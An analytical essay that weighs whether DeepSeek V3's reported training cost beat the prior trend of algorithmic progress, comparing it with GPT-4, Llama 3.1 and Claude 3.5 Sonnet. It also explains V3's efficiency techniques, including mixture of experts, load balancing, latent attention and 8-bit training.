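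The disclosure also makes it harder to explain the price gap between o1 and R1 by markups alone. If o1 had cost OpenAI as little per token as R1 cost DeepSeek, o1's price would have been nearly 180 times its serving cost. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was only about twice what it spent on serving users, although that average includes free users and cheaper models. If OpenAI charged ten times o1's serving cost, o1 cost about 18 times as much per token to run as R1. OpenAI has published neither o1's size nor its serving cost, so the share of the price gap due to markup is unknown. Part of any cost difference could also come from o1 being a larger model, rather than from how well either company runs its chips.

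Liang's leaked remarks, if genuine, suggest that DeepSeek treats price as a matter of policy. In extracts published by the Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面新闻, *DeepSeek融资会议实录*, 2026), he describes a reasonable profit as one that recovers the cost of new equipment in ten months. At that rate, a $30,000 chip would have to earn about $4.10 an hour, twice the rent DeepSeek assumes in its calculations. He also says the company first set one model's price high because it feared too much demand, then cut it to a quarter, although he thought customers would have bought about as much at double that price. Someone tracking only prices would have recorded the cut as a fourfold gain in efficiency. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) describes the company's low-margin pricing as part of a wider policy of restraint.

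### Which measure answers which question

The right measure of algorithmic progress is the compute used in the final training run, compared between equally capable models. This compute is best counted in FLOP, because its dollar cost changes with GPU rental prices. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu use, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

A cheap final run may depend on an expensive search, but the search is better seen as the cost of producing algorithmic progress than as part of the measure of that progress. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million on experiments and finds a method that cuts its final run from $10 million to $5 million. It has lost money on that model, but the method still has a compute multiplier of 2, and the next laboratory can use it without repeating the search. Counting the experiments would make the same method look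 worse for the laboratory that discovered it than for those that copied it.

The total cost, including experiments and staff, matters for other questions. It determines who can take part. A start-up with $6 million could not have built V3 in 2024, because it would first have had to pay for the experiments and the people. Interconnects argues that the low figure could be taken at face value only if DeepSeek had also released its training data and code. Total spending also affects how long progress can continue. If each year's improvement takes more experiments than the last, a steady fall in final-run compute may depend on research budgets that can't grow forever.

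Followers might avoid much of this spending by learning from the leaders what works. A follower that skips experiments should devote a larger share of its compute to final runs, so Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the three companies they studied. MiniMax's share was about twice OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's was hardly higher than OpenAI's, and three companies with wide error margins are too little evidence to show whether followers save this way. Liang's remarks are also mixed. In The Low Down's translation, he says exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, but according to 界面新闻 he also complained that a shortage of computing power limits how many experiments DeepSeek can run.

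The number of chips a company has is most useful for judging how much it can do at once, including how many people it can serve. Ball argues that AI's economic and military benefits come from this capacity, so China could still be far behind even if a Chinese company matched one American model. Price matters to customers and competitors, but neither price nor chip count can show whether V3 was ahead of the earlier rate of progress.

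## Comparing the cost with the earlier trend

V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To judge whether that was surprisingly little, we need an earlier model of similar quality to compare it with and an estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a given quality had been falling. Much of the dispute about DeepSeek came from people choosing different models and estimates.

### Rates known in January 2025

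The oldest estimate in common use comes from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counted the operations that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute, which is a halving every 16 months, or a 1.68-fold fall per year. Even this estimate depends on the starting point. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the measured gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there.

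In OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a post about the same result, Hernandez and Brown warned that they had few data points on a few tasks and declined to extrapolate. They also listed faster falls in the compute needed over shorter periods. In translation, a Transformer used 61 times less compute to beat a system from three years earlier, a fall of about fourfold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a statistical model to estimate that the compute needed for image recognition halved about every nine months. That is a 2.5-fold fall a year, with a range from 1.4 to 10.

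For language models, the standard figure came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. Their starting point was a scaling law:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. To account for better methods, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a parameter or token in a 2023 model counts for more than one in a 2018 model. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to a growth rate for effective compute. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given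 error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), which they round to 8. The estimate leaves out everything after pretraining.

Amodei cited the 2020 estimate of a factor of 1.68 a year, said that progress had probably sped up a lot since, and guessed about 4 for early 2025. He noted that the older figure left out hardware improvements and more efficient ways of running the same model, so his 4 seems to include them. If it does, it agrees well with the estimate from Ho and colleagues. If the price of computing halves every two years, the usual reading of Moore's law, hardware contributes a factor of 1.4 a year, which leaves 2.8 for better methods. Patel and colleagues used the same 4 for compute alone, which is a much stronger claim.

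| What falls | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.68-fold |
| Pretraining compute for a given error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Training cost for a given quality, apparently including hardware | Around 2024 | About 4-fold (a guess) |

Estimates published after V3 are higher, but they were not available in January 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about 10-fold a year, and MIRI estimates about 60-fold a year for catch-up progress.

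### Amodei's calculation

Amodei compared V3 with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his company, Anthropic, had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. With costs falling fourfold a year, he expected a new model of the same quality to cost 3 to 4 times less. He also thought V3 was worse than the American models, "let's say by ~2x on the scaling curve", meaning that DeepSeek would have needed twice the compute to reach their level with the same methods. Multiplying 4 by 2, he concluded that V3 would be on trend if it cost about 8 times less than they did.

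The quality discount is Amodei's judgement, based on Sonnet's lead in real-world programming and in many evaluations, some internal to Anthropic. In DeepSeek's published scores, Sonnet is ahead on software engineering and English factual questions, but V3 is ahead on mathematics, so someone who cared mainly about mathematics would apply no discount, or one in the opposite direction. Amodei acknowledged that a single position on the scaling curve is a crude average over different strengths, though he called the factor of 2 generous to DeepSeek.

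The elapsed time also favours Amodei's conclusion. At his rate, costs take 9.5 to 12 months to fall by 3 to 4 times, which is about the time from Sonnet's training to his essay. But DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, and Amodei describes the American models as 7 to 10 months older. The expected fall over that gap is 2.2 to 3.2 times. With the quality discount, V3 should have been 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper, rather than 8 times cheaper.

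Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Trying out $30 million and $50 million shows how much depends on the missing number. The table gives the cost at which V3 would have been exactly on trend, to set against the actual $5.6 million:

| Assumptions at fourfold a year | If Sonnet cost $30 million | If Sonnet cost $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, with quality discount (8 times cheaper) | $3.8 million | $6.3 million |
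| 10 months, with discount (6.3 times) | $4.7 million | $7.9 million |
| 7 months, with discount (4.5 times) | $6.7 million | $11.1 million |
| 10 months, no discount (3.2 times) | $9.4 million | $15.7 million |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about one and a half times the trend price using Amodei's own factor of 8, which supports his remark that DeepSeek was on trend "at best". If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 cost less than the trend price in every row, though only slightly less in the first. V3 was no cheaper than expected only if Sonnet cost less than $45 million under the first row's assumptions, $35 million under the second's and $25 million under the third's. All three amounts fit the phrase "a few $10M's".

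So the claim that V3 was on trend is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it. Anthropic keeps Sonnet's true cost private, and Amodei, as DeepSeek's competitor, had some interest in a low figure for Sonnet and a large discount for V3. Even in the table's least favourable case, though, the expected cost is less than three times V3's. A threefold gap would matter, since it equals about nine months of progress at Amodei's rate, but it is far smaller than Emanuel's factor of 45.

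Amodei's second comparison is weaker because it uses the price charged to users, which a company can lower without spending less on training. Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost all benchmarks, and was about ten times cheaper to use, so he called V3's saving less steep than one the field had already seen.

Estimates in FLOP can't replace the secret cost either. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Sonnet and 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, about 11 times V3's compute. But Epoch AI inferred these numbers from benchmark scores. It fitted curves relating compute to scores for models whose compute was known, then read off the compute that a model with Sonnet's scores would typically have used. If Anthropic's methods were better than typical, the result is too high. When Epoch AI tested the procedure on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor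 of 2.2 on average, and for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, it gave 4.6 times the true figure. Using such numbers to measure V3's advantage over Sonnet would be circular, because Epoch AI produced them by assuming that Sonnet was about as efficient as a typical model.

### GPT-4 and Llama as starting points

Two other models avoid the problem of Sonnet's secret cost, at least in part. If an old model and a new one are equally good, the implied annual rate is

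(compute of the old model ÷ compute of the new model)^(1 ÷ years between them).

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on the hardware and the length of the training run. V3 came out a little over 21 months later and took 6.4 times less compute, a reduction of 2.8-fold a year. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (D) with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the formula 6 × N × D gives the same total. V3 came out only five months later and took 11.5 times less.

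| Earlier model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3's compute | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | 6.4 | 2.8-fold |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 to 5 × 10^25 (estimate) | 3 to 15 | 6- to 80-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 (disclosed) | 11.5 | About 300-fold |

The same model, V3, therefore looks perfectly ordinary or like the largest jump in the history of the field, depending on the row.

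The GPT-4 row agrees almost exactly with the trend that Ho and colleagues had published nine months before V3. Halving every 8 months for 21 months gives a factor of 6.4, matching the observed factor. In early 2025, Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* combined the 8-month halving with cloud prices at the time to estimate that a final run for a GPT-4-level model should cost about $3 million, and concluded that V3 was no great leap. At the speed and rental price of DeepSeek's own run, the trend gives about $5.5 million, so Just Security must have assumed cheaper or faster computing, or more elapsed time. By either estimate, V3's cost was near or above the trend.

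This comparison treats V3 and GPT-4 as equally capable, but V3 is clearly better. It performs about as well as GPT-4o and comes close to Sonnet, which beat GPT-4 on almost every benchmark. So if the estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, 2.8-fold a year is a lower bound. If matching V3 with GPT-4's methods would have taken twice GPT-4's compute, the rate rises to 4.2-fold a year, and if it would have taken four times as much, to 6.1-fold. The first rate is within the confidence interval of Ho and colleagues, and the second is slightly above it. The rate would also change if the compute estimate were wrong. For models of equal quality, it would be 1.9-fold if GPT-4 actually used half the estimated compute and 4.2-fold if it used double.

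The trend and the comparison also use different measures. Ho and colleagues measured how well pretrained models predict text, while people judged V3 and GPT-4 by how well the finished assistants answered questions. Training after pretraining can improve those answers a great deal at little cost, so a figure above 2.8 was to be expected even if pretraining methods had improved at the old rate.

### Why the Llama comparison misleads

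The 300-fold rate comes partly from the short interval. The gap is only five months, so converting the 11.5-fold saving to an annual rate means raising it to a power greater than two. If the gap were a month longer, the rate would be about 120-fold, and if it were a month shorter, about 1,200-fold. Release dates are poor guides to when a laboratory settled on its methods, so the gap is likely to be off by a month or more. *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the same weakness in trend lines drawn through a handful of models, which have occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

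The choice of Llama is an even bigger problem, because it was not the most efficient model anyone could have trained in July 2024. Meta used a dense design, in which the model uses every parameter for every token, and wrote that it chose this over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible. Researchers had been using mixtures of experts in large language models since at least 2017, and DeepSeek had released one, V2, two months before Llama came out. Llama has 11 times as many active parameters as V3, and the two companies trained on almost the same number of tokens, so the difference in active parameters accounts for nearly all of the gap in compute. The comparison mostly shows the difference between two laboratories' choices in the same year.

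Llama used 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4, despite coming out 16 months later. If GPT-4, Llama and V3 were equally good, efficiency would have got worse between GPT-4 and Llama, then improved 11.5-fold in the five months between Llama and V3. A simpler explanation is that Llama used far more compute than the trend required. On the 8-month trend, a GPT-4-level model should have needed about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by July 2024, and Llama used more than seven times that. Llama may have been better than GPT-4, which would explain part of the excess, but efficiency gains that were already available and that Meta didn't use shouldn't be counted as progress made by V3.

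Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* noted that V3 had matched or beaten Llama with about a tenth of the compute, but warned against treating the improvement as highly unusual, since required compute had been shrinking about threefold a year. That trend alone does not support the conclusion, because at that rate a tenfold saving takes about two years, and the five months between the two models should yield a factor of only 1.6. The conclusion is reasonable only because Llama was such an inefficient baseline.

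Most people who used the comparison drew strong conclusions from it without calculating an annual rate. In a post of 26 December 2024, which Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 Achieves Frontier AI Performance at a Fraction of the Cost* reproduces, Karpathy called V3 a frontier-grade model trained on "a joke of a budget". He wrote that models of this level were supposed to need clusters of about 16,000 GPUs, and concluded that if V3 held up in further tests, it would be a highly impressive display of engineering under limited resources. That seems right as a judgment of DeepSeek's skill, but it doesn't show whether the field had sped up. Willison inferred that a company could now train a model at the 2024 frontier for less than $6 million. This is also true of the final training run, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with Llama.

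Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* used the two models' GPU-hours as an example of how better algorithms can bring meaningful advances even when hardware is limited. The example supports that point, but the elevenfold gap does not measure the progress made in those five months. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) went much further, claiming that algorithmic innovations "can overcome scaling laws". But these innovations shift the scaling curve without eliminating it, so a laboratory with DeepSeek's methods and ten times the compute will still train a better model.

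### How far behind the leading laboratories DeepSeek was

In Epoch AI's analysis of R1, Ege Erdil's best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind in efficiency. Erdil, who had worked on both the image-recognition and the language-model estimates, compared V3 with models the American laboratories had released. That comparison can't establish what the leading laboratories were able to do in private.

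If training costs fall fourfold a year, they halve in six months. If Erdil was right, a leading American laboratory could therefore have trained V3 in December 2024 for about $2.8 million. Multiplying that by Amodei's factor of 8 gives a cost of about $22 million for Sonnet, at the low end of "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost $30 million, DeepSeek was only three or four months behind, and if it cost $45 million, DeepSeek was level. Erdil's estimate and Amodei's description are therefore compatible, but only if Sonnet was fairly cheap.

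DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described a larger gap. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, quote him as saying that twofold disadvantages in each of training efficiency and the use of data meant needing four times the computing power for comparable results. At Amodei's rate, a fourfold gap equals a full year of progress. This is hard to reconcile with V3 unless Liang was describing an earlier position. Otherwise, V3 would have cost four times what an American laboratory needed, and Sonnet would have cost only about $11 million even with the quality discount. Heim and Huang thought V3's reported cost was not unprecedented, given past improvements in efficiency.

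If DeepSeek did lag in this way, V3 showed the public the pace of progress without changing it. People who had used Llama to judge what was possible would still have had good reason to revise their views.

### R1 and the speed of catching up with o1

R1 seemed to show an even faster pace, since it came out only about four months after o1. Heim and Huang point out that DeepSeek had already published results for a preview version in November, only two months after o1. Just Security described V3 as unsurprising but suggested that R1 might be different, because DeepSeek offered it at about 4% of o1's price.

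Nobody can calculate how much training compute fell from o1 to R1, because OpenAI has not published the compute used to train o1. Epoch AI declined to infer it from benchmark scores, since reasoning models use extra compute while they answer, which changes the relation between training compute and results. The delay in months doesn't measure the fall in compute, and neither does the price gap, for the same reasons that prices in general don't measure compute.

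Amodei attributed the short delay to what he called a "crossover point", when reinforcement learning for reasoning was still so new that large gains cost little. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had spent $294,000 on R1's reasoning stage. Increasing that tenfold would have cost another $2.6 million, while increasing V3's pretraining tenfold would have cost another $48 million. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, as on a typical scaling curve, a follower can buy several large gains in the new stage for less than one in the old.

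This advantage runs out quickly. Three tenfold increases would bring the cost of R1's reasoning stage to $294 million, and a fourth would bring it to almost $3 billion. Amodei wrote that companies were already working to raise spending on this stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, and he expected the cheap phase to end soon.

Early gains in a new kind of training also come partly from spending more and partly from using the same compute better. Only the second is algorithmic progress, so a long-run rate has to separate them. Both are unusually easy at first, because nobody has yet removed the obvious waste. In an example from Hernandez and Brown's post, OpenAI retrained its system for playing the video game Dota 2, and the new version surpassed the original three months later with a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that would be a 625-fold fall. That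 figure reflects how much room the first version left for improvement and is very weak evidence of what the following years would bring.

The discovery of the new stage was arguably a large piece of algorithmic progress. R1's training added about 5% to V3's chip time and made the model far better at mathematics and programming. Getting the same improvement from pretraining alone would have taken many times the compute, if it was possible at all. A long-run average should include such discoveries, but we can't tell from one discovery how often they come, and OpenAI had made this one public four months before R1.

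Amodei called R1 much less interesting than V3 from an engineering point of view. A reader replying to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found it strange that he never mentioned R1-Zero, the preliminary model, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark had called significantly more important than R1. R1-Zero showed that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning without first being trained on written examples of reasoning. The reader asked whether the big laboratories already knew this. If they did not, DeepSeek had contributed more than a quick copy of o1, but the long-run rate of algorithmic progress would still be unknown.

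DeepSeek also had not caught up with OpenAI's best model. Patel and colleagues noted that by the end of January, OpenAI had already shared results for o3, which was significantly more capable than o1 and R1.

### The cheapest model gets the attention

V3 became the test case for algorithmic progress because it was so cheap, and this biases the test. Suppose ten laboratories train equally good models in the same month, and their compute varies around the trend by a factor of about two in either direction. The model trained with the least compute will typically have used about a third of the average. If newspapers report only on that model, readers who compare it with an average one will see a roughly threefold improvement. At a trend of threefold a year, that looks like about a year of progress, even though no method improved that month.

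Low cost only partly explains the attention DeepSeek received. Heim and Huang attribute part of it to DeepSeek's openness about its methods, and Patel and colleagues attribute part to the company being Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out a month before R1, was cheaper, and beat R1 on the three benchmarks for which Google gave results, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained cheaper models than V3 without saying so.

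The bias is largest when only the later model set a record for low cost, as in the comparison of Llama, which was expensive for its date, with V3, which was very cheap. The bias is smaller when the earlier model is GPT-4, which was the first publicly known model at its level and therefore also the cheapest at the time.

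## Which techniques made V3 cheap

DeepSeek combined several techniques in V3 that reduced cost in different ways. A mixture of experts cut the number of operations per token. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and careful scheduling got more work out of each chip, while a compressed form of attention made the finished model cheaper to run. The distinction matters because only a fall in operations counts as algorithmic progress in the usual sense.

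### Many small experts

Each layer of a Transformer applies attention and then runs each token separately through a feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. In V3, a router scores how well a token matches each of a layer's 256 routed experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by the scores, to the output of one expert that all tokens share.

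DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The number of operations depends on the parameters in use, while the knowledge a model can hold depends more on the total. The chips must still keep all 671 billion parameters in memory.

Earlier mixture-of-experts models often had only 8 or 16 large experts in a layer and sent each token to one or two. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) split each expert into several smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which keeps the number of operations the same but allows far more combinations. Choosing 8 of 64 experts gives 4.4 billion combinations, compared with 120 for choosing 2 of 16. The paper also introduced shared experts, so that the routed ones would not all have to learn the same common knowledge. Replacing the shared expert with an extra routed one in a small trained model raised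 the model's prediction error from 1.808 to 2.414.

They then looked for other models of about the same quality and compared the operations per token:

| DeepSeek's mixture | Model of similar quality | Operations of that model, relative to the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Older type of mixture with experts 1.5 times as large | 1.35 times |
| 2 billion | Dense model with as many expert parameters, all in use | 5.7 times |
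| 16 billion | Dense model with 7 billion parameters | 2.5 times |
| 145 billion | Dense model with 67 billion parameters | 3.5 times, perhaps 5.5 |

The models of "similar quality" differed on some tests. The 16-billion-parameter mixture answered more trivia questions correctly than the dense model (64.8% against 59.7%) but did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (45.0% against 48.2%). Dai and colleagues also called the experiment with 145 billion parameters preliminary. Still, a compute multiplier of 2.5 or more is large compared with Amodei's examples. Most of it comes from using a mixture at all, which other researchers had developed long before. DeepSeek's own changes account for the factor of 1.35, at least in the small model.

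DeepSeek never trained a dense version of V3, so nobody can measure the multiplier at full size. The best substitute is probably Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba and a less wasteful baseline than Llama. Zhao and colleagues put it at 394 billion operations per token, against 250 billion for V3. Alibaba also trained it on more text, 18 trillion tokens, so the totals are about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen and 3.7 × 10^24 for V3. V3 took about half the operations, and its pretrained version did better on most tests in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 61.6% against Qwen's 54.4%. Any difference in training data would also affect this comparison.

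### Keeping the experts evenly busy

A router left to itself tends to send most tokens to a few favourites. The neglected experts then learn little, and the chips that hold them wait for the overloaded ones. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce along with the prediction error:

penalty = α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here f is proportional to the share of tokens an expert receives, P is its average score from the router, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is large when experts that receive many tokens also have high scores, so training pushes those scores down. This can conflict with the aim of predicting text well, so a stronger penalty balances the experts better but can make the model worse.

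In August 2024, Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed a simpler correction in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. Each expert gets a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but ignores when weighting their outputs. After every training step, the bias goes down slightly if the expert received too many tokens and up slightly if it received too few. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than the average with the penalty and 4% more with the bias. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in that model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion parameters.

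V3 uses this method, though it is not strictly "auxiliary-loss-free", because DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage. The usual penalty spreads the tokens of each passage evenly across the experts, which makes it hard for an expert to specialise in, say, program code. DeepSeek also tested a penalty based only on the balance across a whole batch of passages. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.258 with the usual penalty and 2.253 with either the bias or the batch-wide penalty. A model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The gain therefore seems to come from balancing over more text, and the bias is only one way to do that.

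### Predicting two tokens at once

V3 learned to predict the next two tokens at each position, using a small extra module for the second. The module combines the main model's internal representation at that position with the token that actually comes next, then passes the result through one extra layer. Its error counts towards the training objective, with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 afterwards. DeepSeek hoped the model would learn more from each passage and learn to plan slightly ahead.

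For both this technique and the new balancing method, DeepSeek published ablations at two sizes. The smaller models had 15.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The larger had 228.7 billion and trained on 540 to 578 billion tokens. Each cell gives the result without the technique and then with it:

| Test | Balancing by bias, smaller | Balancing by bias, larger | Two-token prediction, smaller | Two-token prediction, larger |
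|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.727 → 0.724 | 0.656 → 0.652 | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge (%) | 51.0 → 51.8 | 68.3 → 67.2 | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 22.0 → 22.6 | 40.2 → 46.3 | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 27.1 → 29.6 | 70.7 → 74.5 | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |

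Most scores rose, but the size of the benefit is hard to estimate. The largest gain in the table, 9.2 percentage points, was on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so it amounts to 15 problems. The larger models scored slightly lower on MMLU with each technique.

The prediction errors are steadier and suggest small savings. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the older mixture needed 1.35 times the operations to lower its error by 3.2%. At that rate, the 0.6% improvement from better balancing in the larger model would save about 6% of the compute. That is probably an underestimate, because large models need more extra compute for the same percentage improvement, but the saving is far less than a factor of 2.

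Two-token prediction hardly changed the prediction error. It would therefore count as almost no progress in a study like that of Ho and colleagues, who measured how well models predict text, but as a lot of progress in a study based on programming tests. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) point out in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that the extra module also makes each training step longer, which DeepSeek left out of the comparison. The module adds about 4% to the operations per token, by a rough count from V3's dimensions.

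The module's clearer benefit comes after training. DeepSeek can then discard it or use it to predict a second token, which the main model checks while producing the next one. DeepSeek found that 85% to 90% of these predictions were right, which made V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

### Latent attention and the key-value cache

Attention relates a new token to earlier ones using two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. Recomputing these lists at every step would be wasteful, so the chips store them in memory, in the key-value cache. The cache grows with the length of the text, so in long conversations, reading it from memory usually takes more time than the arithmetic.

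V3 has 128 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. Each uses keys and values of 128 numbers. With standard attention, the cache would hold 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers for every token in every layer. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores much less:

1. It compresses the token's internal representation, 7,168 numbers, into a list of 512.
2. It stores that list and 64 more numbers that encode the token's position.
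3. When a later token needs the keys and values, all 128 heads derive theirs from the same 512 numbers.

The chips can save time in step 3 by not writing out the full keys and values. The matrices that would expand the list can be merged with others that attention already applies. This doesn't work with the usual way of encoding position, because the merged matrix would change with the distance between two tokens, so the 64 position numbers are kept separate.

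The cache therefore holds 576 numbers per token and layer. At two bytes each, V3's 61 layers need 70 kilobytes per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues give. Standard attention with the same dimensions would need about 4,000 kilobytes. Few recent models store that much, because designers had already found ways for several heads to share keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 kilobytes per token and Qwen2.5 72B stores 327. A text of 100,000 tokens takes up 52 gigabytes in Llama's cache and 7 in V3's. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in cache size at about 93% and regard it as a main reason for DeepSeek's low prices.

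V3's smaller cache requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated that V3's attention takes as many operations as the rest of the model once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

The model processes whole passages at once during pretraining, so it doesn't use the cache, and a smaller cache alone doesn't make pretraining cheaper. Latent attention could still save training compute if it made the model better, and DeepSeek's ablations for V2 suggested that it did. Epoch AI describes significant gains over the methods in which heads share keys and values, but found it unclear how far to trust those gains. Wang and Kantarcioglu note that latent attention also beat standard attention in those tests. They find this surprising, because compression can only remove information, and they suspect that the separate position numbers explain the result. DeepSeek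 has not reported an ablation of that part, so the reason for the gain remains a guess.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in an 8-bit format called FP8. One bit gives the sign, four set the order of magnitude, and three hold the digits. FP8 is faster than a 16-bit format and takes half the memory, but it covers a narrow range of numbers and rounds them coarsely.

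The narrow range is a problem because some numbers in a network are far larger than the rest. Engineers usually multiply a table of numbers by one scaling factor to fit the format, so a single very large entry can make the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an outlier affects only the numbers in its own group or block.

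Rounding errors also build up when a chip adds thousands of products together. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision while adding up 8-bit products. In one of DeepSeek's tests, with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total into a more precise 32-bit register after every 128 terms. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

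When DeepSeek used the coarser grouping meant for parameters on one of the quantities in the backward pass, a model with 16 billion parameters failed to train. With the final recipe, DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training in models of about 16 billion parameters (trained on 1.33 trillion tokens) and 230 billion parameters (about 0.9 trillion tokens). The prediction errors differed by less than 0.25%, which DeepSeek considers within the random variation between training runs. The difference is small but not negligible next to the 0.4% to 0.6% gained from the new balancing method.

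DeepSeek did not publish how much time the 8-bit format saved. The saving was probably well short of half, since parts of the computation stayed at higher precision and the scaling factors added work. V3's chips did only about 5% more arithmetic per second than Llama's, even though Meta had not used 8-bit training. Time lost to traffic between experts may have offset much of the format's advantage.

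### Hiding the slow links between machines

DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines. Chips exchange data at about 160 gigabytes per second within a machine but only about 50 between machines, so traffic between experts could have taken up much of the run's time.

One countermeasure was to restrict the router so that each token goes to experts in at most four machines. The token crosses the slow links once for each machine, and the fast links inside the machine then pass it to the right chips. Because a token's eight experts could otherwise sit in eight different machines, the limit cuts the maximum number of slow transfers per token from eight to four.

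DualPipe is a schedule for the training run. DeepSeek divided V3's layers among 16 groups of chips, and small batches of text pass through the groups in sequence, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out the corrections. DualPipe splits the work on each batch into four steps: attention, sending tokens to their experts, the experts' computation, and collecting the results. It then pairs a batch moving forwards with one moving backwards, so that the chips can compute for one while the network moves data for the other. DualPipe also feeds in batches from both ends of the sequence, which reduces the time that groups spend waiting for work.

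Zhao and colleagues measured that this waiting still took 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds in each training step. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, leaving fewer for computation. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives formulas for how much idle time DualPipe avoids, but no measured comparison with an ordinary schedule. Wang and Kantarcioglu report that later work found feeding from both ends unnecessary. Feeding from both ends also forces the chips to keep two copies of the parameters.

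### What DeepSeek did not test

All the ablations used models much smaller than V3 or much shorter runs, and even the largest took 2% to 4% of V3's training compute. Zhao and colleagues explain that thorough ablations at full size would have cost too much, so DeepSeek tested each technique on small models, made minor adjustments on larger ones, and then combined them all in a single full run.

This is sensible engineering, but it means that nobody knows what V3 would have cost without any one of its techniques. Multiplying the separate gains would assume that they don't overlap and that they hold at 30 times the compute. DeepSeek also tested balancing and two-token prediction by training for a fixed number of tokens and comparing the scores. Converting a better score into a compute multiplier also requires knowing how much extra training would have produced the same improvement.

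### Which savings a FLOP comparison shows

| Technique | Fewer operations for the same quality | More work from the same chip | Cheaper serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Yes, the largest saving | No, it adds traffic | Yes |
| Balancing by bias | Slightly | Yes, fewer chips wait | Little |
| Two-token prediction | Perhaps, depending on the test | No, about 4% more operations | Yes, up to 1.8 times as fast |
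| Latent attention | Uncertain | No | Yes, a much smaller cache |
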